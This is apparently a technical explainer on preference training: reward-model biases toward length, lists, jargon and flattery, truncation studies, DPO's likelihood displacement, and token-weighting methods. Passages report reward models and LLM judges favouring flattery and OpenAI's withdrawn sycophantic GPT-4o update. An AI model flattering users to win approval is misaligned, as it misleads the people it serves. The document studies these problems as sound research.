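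They also estimated how much individual words contributed to a reward model's score. In one pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths and mindfulness instead, while in the rejected reply, the assistant is glad that the user enjoys drinking. "Alcohol" contributed the most to the chosen reply's score, at +0.72, compared with +0.29 for "mindfulness". In the rejected reply, "alcohol" contributed only +0.14. This is only one example, but the same word contributed about five times as much in the reply that discourages drinking, which shows why a word's contribution can be hard to interpret.

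### Changing one feature at a time

Length was the first surface feature to attract wide attention. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets and that much of the improvement from RLHF at the time came from longer responses. Training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of that improvement.

A correlation with length can't show that length itself is responsible, since longer responses often contain more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. They studied length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each.

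A response that a language model has reworded may be smoother than the original, and that might affect a reward model's score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites.

One study tested four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each pair of responses, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features tested, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

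The 89.5% result is probably the least worrying, though it sounds like the worst. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one. A reward model that had learned exactly this preference would score a response 0.64 points higher for having a list, so it would prefer the list every time in a test where nothing else differed. The preference rate counts only which score is higher, so it can't show that a model favors lists more strongly than the annotators did.

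When reward models and people judged the same pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority on lists only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Yet annotators had favoured jargon only slightly in the training data, choosing the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one response had it. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions that the models liked.

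People chose the flattering version of a response about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, but the LLM judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge may therefore introduce a bias that the human data didn't have.

The rewrites did not always isolate a single feature. In the length example, the short answer lists improved heart health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of exercise. The long one adds jogging, a target of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Some readers would want those details, and rewriting twice does not remove them. Making an answer vague also removes information, so preferring the vague version is a mistake about content as well as style. With 100 pairs per feature, the percentages for people could also be off by ten points either way.

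More recent work suggests that no fixed list of biases fits every reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts reward models for features including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, and reports that the most useful adjustments vary with the dataset and the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences, using feedback from rewritten responses to learn which explanations hold up. Rewriting tests are limited because somebody has to think of a feature before testing it, a weakness that *RewardExplainer* addresses for reward models and Movva and colleagues addressed in the data.

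### Flattery in a released model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

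A thumbs-up differs from a preference label because the user rates a single response, usually with nothing to compare it with. But neither records what the user liked about the response. A user who liked being told that a business plan was brilliant and a user who found the advice useful would press the same button. OpenAI blamed its model's flattery on a combination of changes, so it's unclear how much came from the thumbs ratings alone.

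### How much of a response a reward model needs

Position within a response is also a feature. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated every response in a preference dataset to its opening, trained reward models on these openings, and tested the models on RewardBench. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and three datasets of language model responses, then repeated the experiment on SHP, a dataset of answers and votes by Reddit users.

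| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Reward models trained on only the first half of each response did almost as well as those trained on full responses, and with RLHFlow they did better. DPO gave a similar result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval before preference training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on the first halves. Training on only the first quarters gave no improvement, with a win rate of 21.1%.

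Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the early tokens. They also found that a DPO-trained model's next-token predictions differed most from those of the model it came from near the start of a response. When the trained model wrote only the opening and the original model finished the response, the results compared well, by a reward model's scores, with those from blending the two models throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original model tends to continue in the new style once a response has opened that way.

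The simplest explanation is that quality shows early. A refusal is usually obvious from the first sentence, and a poor writer is often recognisable from the first paragraph. The SHP results support this because they show that the pattern isn't limited to text from language models. The scores for separate categories are less consistent. With Skywork, cutting responses to the first quarter lowered accuracy from 82% to 80% on safety questions, but from 81% to 60% on ordinary chat. With UltraFeedback, accuracy fell more on safety (seven points) than on chat (three points).

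Truncation improved accuracy mainly on reasoning questions, whereas it should help fairly generally if later text is mostly noise. At 40%, the Skywork model's accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning questions but fell in the other three categories, by ten points in chat. The half-point gain in the total came entirely from reasoning. For RLHFlow, halving the responses raised reasoning accuracy from 60% to 84% and changed the other categories by less than three points.

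Jumps that large in one category suggest that training on full responses taught those models something misleading about reasoning answers, and that truncation weakened it. The misleading cue could be length. If 40% of every response is kept, a response that was twice as long as another is still twice as long, so the cue remains, but a gap of 200 tokens shrinks to 80. Nobody has tested this explanation, and there was no such gain with UltraFeedback.

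The benchmark could also overstate how good the truncated models are. If RewardBench's better responses can mostly be recognised by their openings, a reward model that ignores endings will score well. A harder test would put the only mistake near the end, as in the answer about Schrödinger's cat with one wrong word. Some labels may also depend mainly on the opening because the rater read little else, since De Langis and colleagues found that people skip more words as a response goes on.

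The signal may also be spread throughout the response rather than concentrated at the start. A writer who begins clearly and accurately will probably continue that way, so the opening would be enough to predict the label, but the ending might be too. Training on the last 40% would help settle this, but Qi and colleagues report results only for openings.

They are cautious about using truncation as a training method. They think a model trained on truncated data gets "shallow alignment", where it scores better on benchmarks but may match what people actually value less closely. They also say they have no theory of which parts of a response produce a preference.

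The finding cannot hold for pairs like the Moon answers, which become identical when truncated to 40%. Both then consist of the same two sentences, so the margin is zero whichever answer the rater chose, and the reward model learns nothing from the pair.

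## What happens in training when two responses share most of their text

The two Moon answers differ only in a year and in how they name the crew. Some pairs in real datasets are even closer. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a pair from UltraFeedback whose chosen and rejected responses both read "Female." In another pair, both responses said Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one added that he was the protagonist.

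When two responses share most of their text, fewer differences could explain the choice between them, which should make credit assignment easier. But when developers train a policy on such pairs with DPO, the shared text can make the chosen response less probable than it was before training.

### Before and after the divergence point

A token's term in the DPO score depends only on the token and the text before it, so the terms for a shared prefix are equal in both responses and cancel exactly in the margin.

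The same terms cancel in the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the model, so the shared prefix receives no direct training signal. As Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO*, if the policy gives a correct word in the shared prefix a probability of only 30%, DPO does nothing to raise it, even though the word is part of the response that the rater preferred.

Words after the point where the responses diverge don't cancel, even if both responses contain them. Both Moon answers name Armstrong, but halving the probability of his name after "1968" adds β log 2 to the margin, as much as doubling the probability of "1969" does. The policy can therefore lower its loss without becoming more useful, by getting worse at naming the crew whenever it has the year wrong.

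A conventional reward model produces a single score at the final token, so it has no sum of token terms in which the shared ones could cancel. The network's internal calculations for the shared prefix are the same in both responses, but later tokens use them in different contexts. The prefix can't favour either response by itself, but it can affect how much a later difference changes the score, and training can change how the model uses the prefix.

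The reward model's loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so both can fall while the margin grows. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that this affects the policy less directly, because developers then train the policy on its own responses rather than the original pairs. Adding the same amount to every score also has no effect, whereas probabilities must add up to one.

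### How one training step moves both responses

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list with one entry for each adjustable number in the model. An entry gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that number increases. Let g_w be the gradient for the chosen response and g_l the gradient for the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser). One step of DPO on a single pair changes the adjustable numbers by

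C(g_w − g_l), where C = step size × β × sigmoid(−margin)

To estimate the effect on the chosen response, multiply each of these changes by the matching entry of g_w and add up the products. This operation is the dot product, and doing the same with g_l gives the effect on the rejected response:

change in chosen log-probability ≈ C(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C(g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)

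Here |g_w|² is the dot product of g_w with itself. The term g_w·g_l, which appears in both lines, measures how much a change that makes one response more probable also makes the other more probable. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

Suppose |g_w|² = 4, |g_l|² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5. The chosen log-probability changes by C(4 − 5) = −C, and the rejected one by C(5 − 9) = −4C. Both responses have become less probable, but the rejected one has fallen further, so the gap between them has grown by 3C and the loss has gone down. Other values give other outcomes:

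| Squared length of g_w | Squared length of g_l | Dot product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +C | −6C | +7C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +C | +3C |

The gap changes by C|g_w − g_l|², which is never negative. The probabilities of the two responses move in opposite directions only if the dot product of their gradients is smaller than both squared lengths. Otherwise both rise or both fall, depending on which gradient is longer.

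Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes both responses less probable. One of their other training runs on the same dataset ended with both responses more probable.

### A difference at the end and a difference in the middle

The simplest pair has one token in each response. Yuan and colleagues analysed this case in a model where training can change only the last layer, which turns the hidden state *h*, a row of numbers representing the text so far, into probabilities for the next token. They assumed that the model initially gives M tokens equal probability. The dot product of the two log-probability gradients is then −|h|²/M, and each gradient's squared length is (1 − 1/M)|h|². Substituting these into the formulas shows that the chosen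 token's log-probability rises by C|h|² and the rejected token's falls by the same amount.

The result also holds for the final token of two longer responses that differ only there. But the full responses may still fall, because the same adjustable numbers produce the probabilities of the earlier tokens. Let *a* be the gradient of the shared prefix, and b_w and b_l the gradients of the two final tokens. The formulas become

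change in chosen ≈ C(|h|² + a·(b_w − b_l))

change in rejected ≈ C(−|h|² + a·(b_w − b_l))

The second term, the change in the log-probability of the prefix, is the same in both lines. If it equals −3|h|², the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2C|h|² and that of the rejected response falls by 4C|h|². The prefix has become less probable only as a side effect of training on the last token. With a long prefix, this side effect is more likely to outweigh the change at the last token.

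Now suppose the responses differ at one token in the middle and then continue identically. In a further simplified model, Yuan and colleagues worked out what happens to each part of the chosen response. The tokens before the difference don't change. The token that differs becomes more probable, in proportion to

1 + (probability of the rejected token) − (probability of the chosen token)

If "1969" starts at 90% and "1968" at 5%, the gain at the year is 0.15. The shared tokens afterwards become less probable if the policy assigns each of them at least as high a probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and assigns every alternative no higher a probability. Suppose only two words could come next, and the right one has a probability of 90% after "1969" and 80% after "1968". Its log-probability after "1969" then falls by 0.02 on the same scale, so eight such tokens would cancel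 out the gain at the year.

The fall comes from two opposing pushes. DPO pushes the shared word's probability up after "1969" and down after "1968". The push is stronger where the word is less likely to begin with, which is after "1968", so the net effect is a fall. This calculation assumes that each push acts in full on both contexts. In a real network, each push carries over only partly to the other context, so the fall could be smaller or might not happen.

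Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more probable. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen answer became less probable, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the words the answers shared were almost parallel.

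The pattern fits the theory, but the size of the effect doesn't. For both longer answers, the measured dot products were still small enough that the formulas predicted a rise in the chosen response's probability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the estimate was too rough, since it is reliable only for very small steps.

### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, other responses must become more probable, and the DPO loss doesn't determine which ones. Suppose the policy gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 10%. If these fall to 2% and 1%, the ratio and the loss stay the same, but 27% of the probability moves to answers that no rater has seen. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that a policy can distribute this remaining probability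 in any way and still minimise the DPO loss.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They showed that it can be catastrophic even in a very small experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They first gave each model ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

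| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

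The third row is mostly harmless, though it looks alarming, because the model's answer still expresses agreement and only the spelling changes. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

A language model stores a row of numbers for each token, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's row with the hidden state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" row minus the "Never" row. In a made-up example with two numbers per row, "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 2). The first number represents the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves (0, 2). The dot product of this direction with "No" is 2, but with "Yes" it is 4, so training raises the score of "Yes" more than the score of "No".

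This doesn't contradict the proof that a chosen token always becomes more likely when it is the whole response, because that proof keeps the hidden state fixed and "Yes" gains through changes in the hidden state. Kim and colleagues also found that training on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but they took only a single step. When they took one step on a large set of pairs instead, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

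Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to responses with related meanings. Their theory treats every response as separate. A response that won all its comparisons should then always become more probable, because the policy never predicts a win with complete certainty. In practice, an update for one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses.

### Which pairs cause it

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had already linked the problem to near-identical responses. They saw the chosen response's probability fall during DPO on datasets where the paired responses had a small edit distance, meaning a few changes would turn one into the other.

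Razin and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict displacement in ordinary datasets. Add up the hidden states at every token of the chosen response to get H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

The score has the same form as the formula for the chosen response's change, but with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a higher score should mean a larger fall.

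They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test. A model can represent two polite refusals very similarly even when they share hardly a phrase, so counting changed words can miss that similarity.

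Response length accounts for some of the score's success. In the Llama model, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states in a pair were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score by adding terms. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses.

Razin and colleagues then examined a case where displacement could do harm. They took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most unsafe requests and had them write two responses to each of a set of such requests. They labeled refusals as preferred over other responses and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

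DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the preferred response was a refusal in every pair that contained one. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than another remedy, keeping all the pairs and adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

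The filter tended to remove pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers and to keep mixed pairs, with one of each. The label in a mixed pair is about refusing, while the label in a pair of refusals can only be about something else, such as the wording. The filter's benefit may therefore come partly from more informative labels and not only from less similar hidden states. Still, training on only the unmixed pairs lowered refusal rates as much as training on the full dataset, so those pairs were enough to cause the harm.

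### Losses that protect the chosen response

Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was before training. Write s_w and s_l for the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, each β times the log of the new probability over the old one. The loss is

−log sigmoid( s_w − s_l − λ·max(0, −s_w) )

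Suppose β is 0.1 and λ is 50, and training halves the chosen response's probability and reduces the rejected response's to an eighth of its starting value. The ordinary DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63, but the DPO-Positive loss rises from 0.69 to 3.36.

The penalty stops once the chosen response is back at its original probability. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that the main problem remains, because the policy can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected response less probable. They also criticise adding an imitation term to DPO, because the term doesn't help if its weight is too small and moves the policy far from its starting point if its weight is too large. With the common settings of β = 0.1 and an imitation weight of 1, the imitation term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as the preference term does.

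Cho and colleagues' loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's new probability with a mixture of its new and old probabilities. Suppose the chosen response starts at 40% and the rejected one at 10%, a ratio of 4. If training takes them to 20% and 0.1%, the ratio rises to 200 and DPO's loss falls. With an equal mixture, the rejected response counts as 5.05%, so the ratio is 3.96 and Bounded-DPO's loss is slightly higher than at the start. Cho and colleagues proved that with an equal mixture the chosen response can't lose more than half its original probability, provided the loss falls at every step. The proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss could fall even if one chosen response lost more than half its probability.

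*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's score by a number *f* between 0 and 1. In the example with 4, 9 and 5, and with the same C, the chosen response changes by C(4 − 5*f*) and the rejected one by C(5 − 9*f*). At *f* = 0.7, the chosen response rises by 0.5C and the rejected one falls by 1.3C. The gap between them grows by 1.8C instead of 3C. Yang and colleagues recommend values of *f* close to 1 to limit this loss of separation, but at *f* = 0.95 the chosen response in this example would still fall.

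The multiplier helps only if the two gradients have a positive dot product, as they did in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs the team measured. The multiplier also stops the gradients on the shared prefix from cancelling. A fraction 1 − f of the upward push on the prefix remains, so the policy learns to imitate the text that both responses share.

Yuan and colleagues suggested a different correction, dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting. In the same example, the chosen response then rises by a third of C and the rejected one falls by half of C. Neither can move the wrong way under their estimate, but they proposed this as a possible design, not a tested method.

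Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. DPO builds this penalty from the function t log t, where *t* is a response's new probability divided by its old one, and the function is lowest at t = 0.37. That causes no trouble when the penalty covers every possible response, because the probabilities must add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss also solves a version of the optimization problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The best policy for that version cuts each of those responses to 37% of its old probability or less, as long as some response outside the dataset is at least as good.

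They call a function displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at t = 1 or above. This condition is necessary for preventing the fall, but they haven't proved that it is sufficient. Their example, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the loss, each response's score becomes β(log t)/t instead of β log t. Halving a response's probability from t = 1 lowers its score twice as much as in DPO, so a drop in the chosen response's probability raises the loss more.

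The change also means the rejected response's probability doesn't have to fall as far. With β = 0.01, the value they used, cutting that probability by a factor of 100 adds 4.6 to the margin, compared with 0.05 in DPO. The training signal therefore fades much sooner.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those from the model before training.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
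|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

The chosen responses still became less probable under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Of those that fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO clearly prevented the damage from long training. But neither SquaredPO nor DPO at its best improved much on the original model, so this experiment can't show whether SquaredPO learns preferences well.

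### When a few tokens hold the answer

Some tasks routinely produce nearly identical pairs of responses. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to turn text into structured records, for example by labelling what a patient's message to a clinic was about. The records are in JSON, a format full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names. On average, only 20.0% of the tokens in the patient-message records determined whether the answer was right. In their other task, extracting terms and relations from scientific text, the share was 13.4%.

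Fodeh and colleagues built each rejected record by making a small, realistic mistake in a correct one, such as a wrong label. The brackets and field names before the mistake cancel out, but those after it take up part of each update even though they have nothing to do with the mistake. The researchers call this gradient dilution.

They describe a second problem, preferred-token erosion, in which a correct token becomes less probable while the margin improves. Suppose the log-probability of a rare but correct label falls by 0.5, that of the rest of the chosen record rises by 0.2, and that of the rejected record falls by 1. The margin grows by 0.7, but the policy is now less likely to produce the label the pair was supposed to teach.

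The TAB-PO method keeps the DPO loss and adds an imitation term for uncertain tokens. At each step, this term trains the policy to make tokens in the chosen record more likely if it currently gives them less than 87% probability. These can include tokens in the shared prefix, which DPO can't correct. Unlike the methods that weight every token by its estimated importance, TAB-PO leaves the preference part of the loss unchanged.

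Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.6 out of 100 on relation extraction after supervised training, 51.1 after DPO, 51.0 after DPO-Positive and 56.6 after TAB-PO. Across all models and measures, TAB-PO beat the best of six alternative methods in 39 of 42 comparisons.

Because the chosen record was always correct, the added term gives the model extra training on the hardest parts of the right answer. Some of the gain could come from that training rather than from repairing DPO. The method is also sensitive to its threshold. When the team lowered it from 87% to 25%, a smaller Llama model's score for detailed labels of patient messages fell from 78.1 to 48.6, well below the 70.7 it scored with plain DPO.

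### When a falling probability does harm

The probability of a long response can fall sharply without any visible change in what the policy writes. If each of 400 tokens falls from 90% to 89%, the whole response becomes about 87 times less probable. The policy may be spreading probability over other good phrasings of the same answer. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

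Sometimes the chosen response should become less probable. It may have been only the better of two poor answers, or have won one comparison and lost several others. Kim and colleagues proved that, when responses don't influence one another, DPO lowers a response's probability exactly when it wins less often than the policy predicts. If the policy predicts that a response will win 88% of the time but raters choose it only 70% of the time, its probability should fall.

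A fall in the chosen response's probability is more likely to do harm when the policy should reproduce that response, because few alternatives are equally good. Examples include a verified solution to a maths problem, a correct record, and an answer written by a stronger model. Suppose the policy gives the year of the Moon landing as 1969 with 90% probability, 1968 with 8% and 1967 with 2%. If training changes these to 60%, 1% and 39%, the odds of 1969 over 1968 rise from 11 to 60, which lowers the loss, but the policy now gets the year wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%.

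Safety training can also go wrong in the opposite direction. If the rejected response contains dangerous instructions and both responses become more probable, as in the last row of the table of gradients, the margin grows while the policy becomes more likely to write those instructions. Developers could not detect this from the margin or the chosen response's probability. They would also have to track the rejected response's probability and check what the policy writes, as Razin and colleagues did when they counted refusals.

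## Estimating which tokens deserve the credit or blame

DPO gives every token's term the same weight, so wording that had nothing to do with the rater's choice still affects the update. Several methods keep the ordinary preference labels but estimate a separate weight for each token. They replace the plain sums in the margin with weighted ones:

margin = β Σ wₜ log(π(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ)) − β Σ vₜ log(π(bₜ) / π₀(bₜ))

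Here aₜ is a token in the chosen response and wₜ is its weight, while bₜ is a token in the rejected response and vₜ is its weight. Each probability depends on the text before the token. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. A weight of 2 doubles a token's contribution, and a weight of 0 removes it.

The labels alone can't determine the weights, because different weights can predict exactly the same choices. Each method therefore has to assume something about what distinguishes important tokens.

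Suppose a user asks how many wheels two tricycles have. The chosen answer is "2 × 3 = 6, so there are 6 wheels." The rejected answer is "2 × 2 = 4, making 4 wheels." The mistake is the second 2. Both 4s follow from it, and "making" is just a different phrasing. A good method would put most of the blame on the second 2.

### Weights from the policy's own confidence

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method called DPO-BMC. A language model first rewrites the rejected response into a better one, so that the two differ mainly in what needed fixing. Tokens that differ between the responses then get this weight:

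weight = 1 + min(1/p, δ)

The policy currently assigns the token a probability of p, and the cap δ worked best at about 3. Shared tokens keep a weight of 1.

The formula gives more weight to less likely tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong stretch usually had a low probability, while the tokens after it had higher probabilities because they followed naturally from the first. In the tricycle answer, the policy might give the first 4 a probability of 99% after "2 × 2 =". That 4 would then get a weight of about 2, the lowest a differing token can get, which is reasonable because 4 is the correct product.

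But an unlikely token isn't necessarily an important one. If the policy tends to confuse tricycles with bicycles, it might give the wrong 2 a probability of 60%, which results in a weight of 2.7. If it gives "making" a probability of 10%, that word gets a weight of 4. The higher the probability the policy gives a mistake, the less extra weight the mistake receives.

Jiang and colleagues tested the rewriting and the weighting separately on Llama 3 8B. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 16.0% with DPO, 17.7% with the weights alone, 20.6% with the rewritten pairs alone and 22.4% with both. Rewriting therefore helped more than weighting. The team also had a language model score how much each token improved or worsened the response. Using those scores as weights on the original pairs gave a win rate of 17.2%.

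### Weights from two contrasting models

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) estimated token weights by comparing two models. In the most successful version, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A token's estimated reward r is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first model to its probability under the second, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. The token's weight is e^r in a chosen response and e^(−r) in a rejected one, so weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 for chosen tokens and from 0.22 to 1.65 for rejected tokens.

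In a safety test with Llama 2 7B, a classifier labeled 96.7% of responses safe after TIS-DPO, compared with 74.4% after DPO. Giving every token a weight of 1 in TIS-DPO lowered its result to 74.9%, so the estimated weights made a large difference. Random weights produced only 21%, but this was probably an unfair test. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. If so, about a quarter were negative and pushed training in the wrong direction on those tokens.

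This method's weakness is that both models learn from the same labels, so they can also learn the same incidental differences. Suppose rejected answers in the dataset often contain "making", and the model trained on swapped labels gives the word twice the probability the other model does. "Making" then gets the maximum weight of 1.65. If the tricycle mistake is too rare for the models to differ on it, the wrong 2 gets a weight of only 1. The weights then strengthen a shortcut that the original labels did not rule out.

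Another version of TIS-DPO creates its contrast with instructions, telling one copy of the model that it is a harmless assistant and another that it is a harmful one. The instructions add information about what should matter, but this version barely improved on DPO with Llama 2 (75.9% safe) and did slightly worse than DPO with Mistral. It worked better on pairs the model had written itself, raising the share of safe responses from 49.8% to 68.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the estimates are less accurate on text unlike the model's own.

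### Weights from matching the two responses

A word that appears in both responses seems unlikely to explain why one of them won. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, therefore reduce the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. Their method, AAO, compares tokens by their embeddings, the vectors that the language model stores for them. A token whose best match has a high similarity S, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets a weight of (1 − S)², so an exact match gets 0. Tokens with no close match get a weight of 1 or slightly more.

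AAO ignores context because a token's stored row is the same wherever the token appears. The wrong 2 in "2 × 2" matches the correct 2 at the start of the chosen answer, so the wrong 2 gets a weight of 0. AAO therefore doesn't penalize the one token that caused the mistake, but still penalizes "making". Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *GAW-PO* with a similar arithmetic example.

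Li and colleagues still report large gains. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model had a win rate of 42.7% when trained with AAO, 29.6% with DPO and 27.9% with random weights. But AAO also adds a loss term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, which may explain some of the gain. When Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO on mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, it scored half a point below DPO on average, though they used fixed values for two similarity thresholds that the original method learns during training.

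*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) takes order into account. It finds the longest stretch of text that both responses share, then repeats the search in the text on either side. In the tricycle example, the first 2 in one answer now matches the first 2 in the other, and the method correctly marks the second 2 as different. But it gives every differing token in the rejected response a weight of 2, so "making" and both 4s get as much blame as the mistake. Shared tokens in the rejected response get a weight of 0.5, and all tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

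Lai and colleagues developed the method for Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children, in which a model should not go along with a child's wrong answer or change of subject. They trained models on 912 pairs of replies and tested them on 182 dialogues. In each pair, a language model had made small edits to turn a good reply into a bad one or the reverse. The table shows their results with Qwen2.5 7B. Repetition is the rate at which four-word sequences recur.

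| Which response has weights of 2 and 0.5 | Direct push on a shared prefix | Replies that didn't go along with the child | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected only (TD-DPO) | Up, at half strength | 92.3% | 0.33% |
| Both | None | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Neither (DPO) | None | 86.8% | 4.13% |
| Chosen only | Down, at half strength | 80.8% | 5.28% |

The second column follows from the formula. Giving the rejected response a lower weight, as in *DPO-Shift*, stops the shared prefix from cancelling, so the policy partly learns to imitate that prefix.

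Lai and colleagues explain their results differently, saying that lower weights prevent unnecessary changes to shared text. Shared text did change less with TD-DPO than with DPO. But removing shared tokens from both sides of the loss produced 87.9% acceptable replies, only two more out of 182 than DPO, so ignoring shared text isn't enough to explain the improvement. Some of it may come from imitation and some from the double weight on differing tokens.

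### Weights from gradients

A token's gradient depends on the text before it, so weights based on gradients can take context into account. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced TI-DPO, which gives more weight to tokens that strongly affect the model's output. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, it measures that effect by the size of a gradient and combines it with a bell curve over positions in the response. The size of a gradient can't show whether a token's influence was good or bad. If one of the 2s in "2 × 2 = 4" is wrong, the correct one could get as much weight, because both affect the product.

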